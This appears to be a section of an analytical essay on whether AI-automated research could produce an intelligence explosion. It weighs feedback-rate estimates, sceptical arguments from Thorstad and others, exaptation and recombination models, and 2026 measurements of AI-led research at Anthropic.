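Research could speed up sharply even if r is below 1. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) extends existing trends. It estimates that the cost of running AI systems at a given level of ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power available for running them grows 2.5-fold. Together these trends would increase AI research effort about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4% a year.

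Suppose that AI contributes 1% as much research as people do. Six months later it would contribute about 5% as much, and hardly anyone outside the field might notice. It would catch up with people after about 17 months and contribute nearly six times as much after two years. A steady trend would have almost no visible effect until it reached the level that mattered, as with the first non-stop transatlantic flight.

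This forecast assumes that AI research adds to human research, so it doesn't matter which tasks the AI can do. It also assumes that the trends will last. Forethought expects that the largest training runs can use about 10,000 times more computation before they reach limits such as electricity supply. At the recent growth rate of 4.5-fold a year, they would reach those limits in about six years.

### Thorstad on growth assumptions

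In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume too much growth. For self-improving AI to quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, growth would have to accelerate for a long time. This would be unusual. The accelerating growth of world population, for example, did not last. Thorstad therefore argues that such forecasts need correspondingly strong evidence.

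He also argues that good ideas get harder to find because researchers find the easiest ones first. Every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

The chip example, however, suggests a high r of roughly 5, which agrees with the estimate for graphics processors. An 18-fold increase in effort is about 4.2 doublings. If chips doubled in capacity every two years, they went through about 21.5 doublings in the same period. Dividing 21.5 by 4.2 gives r, assuming that cumulative effort grew about as fast as yearly effort. Each doubling needed more work than the last, as Thorstad says, but capacity grew faster than the effort required, so chips that did the work themselves would have more than kept up.

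Thorstad's argument about *sustained* growth is harder to answer. An r estimated from the past decade describes only the improvements researchers have already made. Eth and Davidson accept that r must eventually fall to zero as software approaches physical limits. They reasonably argue that there is no good reason to expect those limits to be just above human ability, but r could fall below 1 long before software gets near them.

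The equation also treats halving the cost of running a model as doubling the amount of research. It predicts the quantity of research, whereas Thorstad is asking about intelligence. As Ho and Whitfill remark, unlimited copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would probably change very little. Researchers would need to know what smarter systems, as opposed to more numerous ones, add to research, and they have very little data on that.

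### Exaptation and the missing date

An exaptation has no earlier record in its new use, so extrapolating a trend can't predict when it will arrive. The feedback equation can still show what effect it would have.

If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes one month, the equation reaches infinity after about 9.2 months. If researchers discover at the start that an existing system makes their work four times as fast, the time falls to 2.3 months. If r is 0.8, the same discovery cuts the time for ten doublings from 25 months to about six, but each doubling still takes longer than the last. So an exaptation that only speeds up research could greatly change the timing without affecting whether progress runs away.

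An exaptation could matter more if it automated the last part of research that people still had to do. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research can be at most ten times as fast as before. A system that turned out to be good at the remaining 10% would remove that limit at once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that better performance on general tasks may not improve the specific activities that hold AI research back. A modest gain in one of those activities could therefore speed up research far more than a large gain on a popular benchmark, which might have no effect.

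The warning sign would be an existing system turning out to be useful for AI research, though nobody built it for that. There have been two mild cases, but both are doubtful exaptations because writing code for AI research is still a form of programming. GitHub sold its Copilot assistant to programmers in general, and several AI researchers told Eth and Davidson that it roughly doubled their productivity while programming. People often overestimate such gains, and programming is only part of research. In 2024 the evaluation organisation METR found that OpenAI's o1-preview could make some progress on two of seven AI research tasks.

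A model can also gain new uses after training ends, much as doctors found new uses for an unchanged drug. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single improvement in how people used or adjusted a finished model often helped as much in a particular field as a more than fivefold increase in training computation, and occasionally as much as a roughly 100-fold increase. If training computation doubles every six months, these gains equal about 14 and 40 months of progress. They are large for a forecast measured in months, but far below the ten years of progress that AI Impacts required for a discontinuity. Forecasters should therefore retest old models when better tools appear, as well as test new ones.

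An older sceptical post, *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, argues that intelligence, like evolution, relies on luck to find anything really new. If each discovery is also further from the last, smarter systems may not make discoveries any faster.

Luck depends partly on the number of attempts. Thousands of AI researchers could run into more accidents than a few hundred human researchers, and could search old results for effects that nobody had used. They would still need to run experiments for accidents to happen, so a shortage of chips would slow this kind of discovery too.

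### Can AI systems find new uses for things?

If only people can recognise a new use, they will remain a bottleneck however capable AI becomes at everything else. Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman defended this view in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), extending Kauffman's claim that nobody can list all the uses of an object. An engine block can hold down papers or crack a coconut, depending on what somebody wants and what else is to hand. They argue that an algorithm can't find a use outside the possibilities its designers defined in advance, while a living thing can, because it has goals of its own and a body to pursue them with.

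The argument is weakest where it infers fixed uses from fixed rules. A typewriter has a fixed set of keys, but people can use it to describe things its makers never imagined. A language model likewise produces text from a fixed vocabulary without consulting a list of permitted uses. People don't need a complete list of an engine block's uses to think of another. Roli and colleagues' point about goals is stronger, because somebody usually tells an AI system what to look for.

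Psychologists have a standard test in which people think of unusual uses for ordinary objects. Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini gave it to 256 people and three chatbots in 2023, using a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots' answers scored higher on average, though the best human answers were as good or better. This is evidence against the claim that software can't suggest unusual uses at all. But nobody had to make the suggestions work, and a chatbot may have read many similar answers during training. Another 2023 study, MacGyver, tested models on more than 1,600 practical problems that required using objects in unusual ways, and the models often proposed steps that were physically impossible. Models have improved so much since then that this failure is weak evidence about current ones.

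Drug research is a harder test because a laboratory can check the answer. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that its AI system Robin had suggested treating dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, with ripasudil, a drug doctors already used for glaucoma. Laboratory tests found that ripasudil helped retinal cells clear away debris, the effect Robin had been looking for, but this isn't evidence that the drug helps patients.

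By the standard that Andriani and colleagues applied to drugs, a successful move of this kind could count as an exaptation. But it would be the easier kind, because people chose the disease and Robin searched for a treatment. An AI system looking for ways to speed up AI research would also have a known need and a large stock of existing methods to search. Kauffman's argument is more persuasive for uses that nobody wants yet, and an intelligence explosion may not require any of those.

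General ability could also make such searches less dependent on luck, as it did for humans. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the institute that published Yudkowsky's report, also mentions AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself in three days to play Go far better than any person. That example is less relevant here because Go has fixed rules and a clear way to tell who has won.

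### Recombination and the supply of tests

If the combinatorial growth equation applied to AI, researchers would accumulate methods for years with little change in the pace of progress, and then find useful combinations faster and faster.

A shortage of methods seems unlikely to cause a quiet phase now. AI researchers have published thousands of methods, and even 1,000 form almost half a million pairs. The supply of tests is a more plausible limit, as it was for Weitzman's plant breeders. Progress would then speed up only if tests got cheaper or laboratories got better at choosing what to test, and AI systems might help with both.

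Jones's cookbook model can show how much growth depends on the quality of the combinations. Suppose AI systems do the research instead of a growing population, their output is proportional to the productivity of the best recipe, and each unit of output is enough to evaluate a fixed number of new ingredients. In the simplest case, the best productivity is proportional to N, the number of ingredients, so N grows at a rate proportional to itself. This growth is exponential, as in the feedback equation when r is exactly 1.

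A small change in the assumed distribution of recipe productivity can change the outcome. If productivity follows a bell curve, the best recipe improves only with the square root of N, which is equivalent to an r of 0.5, and progress slows. If excellent recipes are common enough for productivity to follow a Pareto distribution, the productivity of the best recipe rises exponentially with N, and the result is runaway growth. Nobody knows which distribution describes AI methods. Developers could get some idea by recording the results of every combination they test, including the failures, and checking how often very large gains occur.

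### AI research in 2026

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each part of it. The company did not find a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

These findings are consistent, because a 26% share of the work isn't enough to double the pace. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the other 74% at their usual speed, the work would go about 1.35 times as fast. If Claude's work were instead added to what people already do, total work would also rise by about 35%. And if labour makes up only a third of research input, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, a 35% increase in labour speeds up research by only about 11%. A speedup that small would be hard to separate from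 the effects of new staff and new chips.

The share's growth is more striking than its level, but two measurements are too few to extend a trend reliably. If the share rises by another 25 percentage points in six months, it will reach about 51% in February 2027. If it instead follows an S-curve that passes through 1% and 26%, it will reach about 92% by then. Even a share of 100% wouldn't guarantee an intelligence explosion, because fully automated research can still slow down if r is below 1.

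*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction. A feedback loop exists whenever a technology helps to improve itself, and AI has long had such loops. The paper reserves the term *self-sustaining acceleration* for a stronger condition, in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress even if outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power for training, do not grow.

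By that definition, faster progress at an AI company is weak evidence of an intelligence explosion while the company is also growing. Ho and Whitfill report that OpenAI had more than doubled its stock of computing power in a year and that AI companies were almost doubling their staff annually. To show that acceleration could sustain itself, a company would have to hold computing power and staff constant for a while, which it has little commercial reason to do, or measure their effects well enough to subtract them.

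So far, this evidence fits adaptation best. Anthropic and its competitors train AI systems to program and do research, measure the results, and use the better systems in their own work. But the measurements can't rule out the other two models. A record of who led a piece of work doesn't show whether developers had trained for the useful ability, or whether the improvement came from combining existing methods.

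### How assumptions about history shape the forecasts

Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements about the future of AI are largely disagreements about history. They use "transformationalists" for people who expect AI to change society profoundly. Strong transformationalists think this is inevitable, while weak ones think it is likely. Among the skeptics, weak ones also make long-range forecasts but fit different curves to the past, and strong ones doubt that anyone can usefully forecast technology so far ahead.

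They say that everyone in this debate has to answer three questions, if only by assuming an answer. Can a machine be intelligent, and would we know if it were? How far ahead can anyone sensibly predict? And will innovations grow faster than the obstacles they meet? If obstacles grow faster, progress stagnates. If both grow at the same rate, growth is steady, and if innovations grow faster, the result is a singularity.

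These three outcomes closely match an r below, equal to or above 1. Fisher and Severini think such questions have no scientific answer. That seems too pessimistic here, because researchers can measure r for particular fields and could run the experiments that Ho and Whitfill propose. But the choice of field is a judgement about which history is relevant. Using real data, a forecaster who treats AI as part of the general economy would choose an r of about 0.3 and expect automated research to slow down, one who compares it with chess programs would choose 0.83, and one who compares it with chips would choose 5.

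The choice of measure has the same effect. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, and remark that transformationalists would expect it to double. But an intelligence explosion is possible while research productivity falls if the amount of research grows fast enough to compensate, as it did for chips. Someone who measures progress by output per researcher will see decline in the same records that show exponential growth in total output.

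A belief in adaptation, exaptation or recombination is partly an assumption of this kind. Someone who thinks past improvement came from steady refinement will trust the estimates of r, while someone who remembers that AI's chips came from video games will expect the next important part to come from outside the data. Expert surveys don't remove the problem, since the experts have their own views of history. Fisher and Severini note that about 68% of respondents to one influential survey came from conferences run by the people who conducted it.

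If companies kept detailed enough records of their AI research over the next few years, those records could provide evidence for one model over another. More than one model could be right, because a company might combine old methods in a system that proves useful for an unexpected job and then spend years refining it.

| What to check | Favours adaptation | Favours exaptation | Favours recombination |
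|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of software progress | Doubling times change by a steady proportion | The pace changes abruptly after a system gains a new use | A long slow phase ends in rapid acceleration |
| Origin of the most useful abilities | Developers trained and tested models for AI research | Developers built the system for another job | Researchers joined methods that already existed |
| Old models, retested on AI research | They do about as well as earlier tests predicted | They turn out to have valuable abilities that nobody had tested | They improve when researchers add parts from other systems |
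| More computing power for tests, with the same researchers | Gains match the measured returns to computing power | Researchers notice more useful side effects | Useful combinations increase roughly in line with tests |
| Forecasts made a year earlier | Extended trends are fairly accurate | Trends miss the date, but searches of existing systems give some warning | Trends are too low, but a rising share of combined methods gives some warning |
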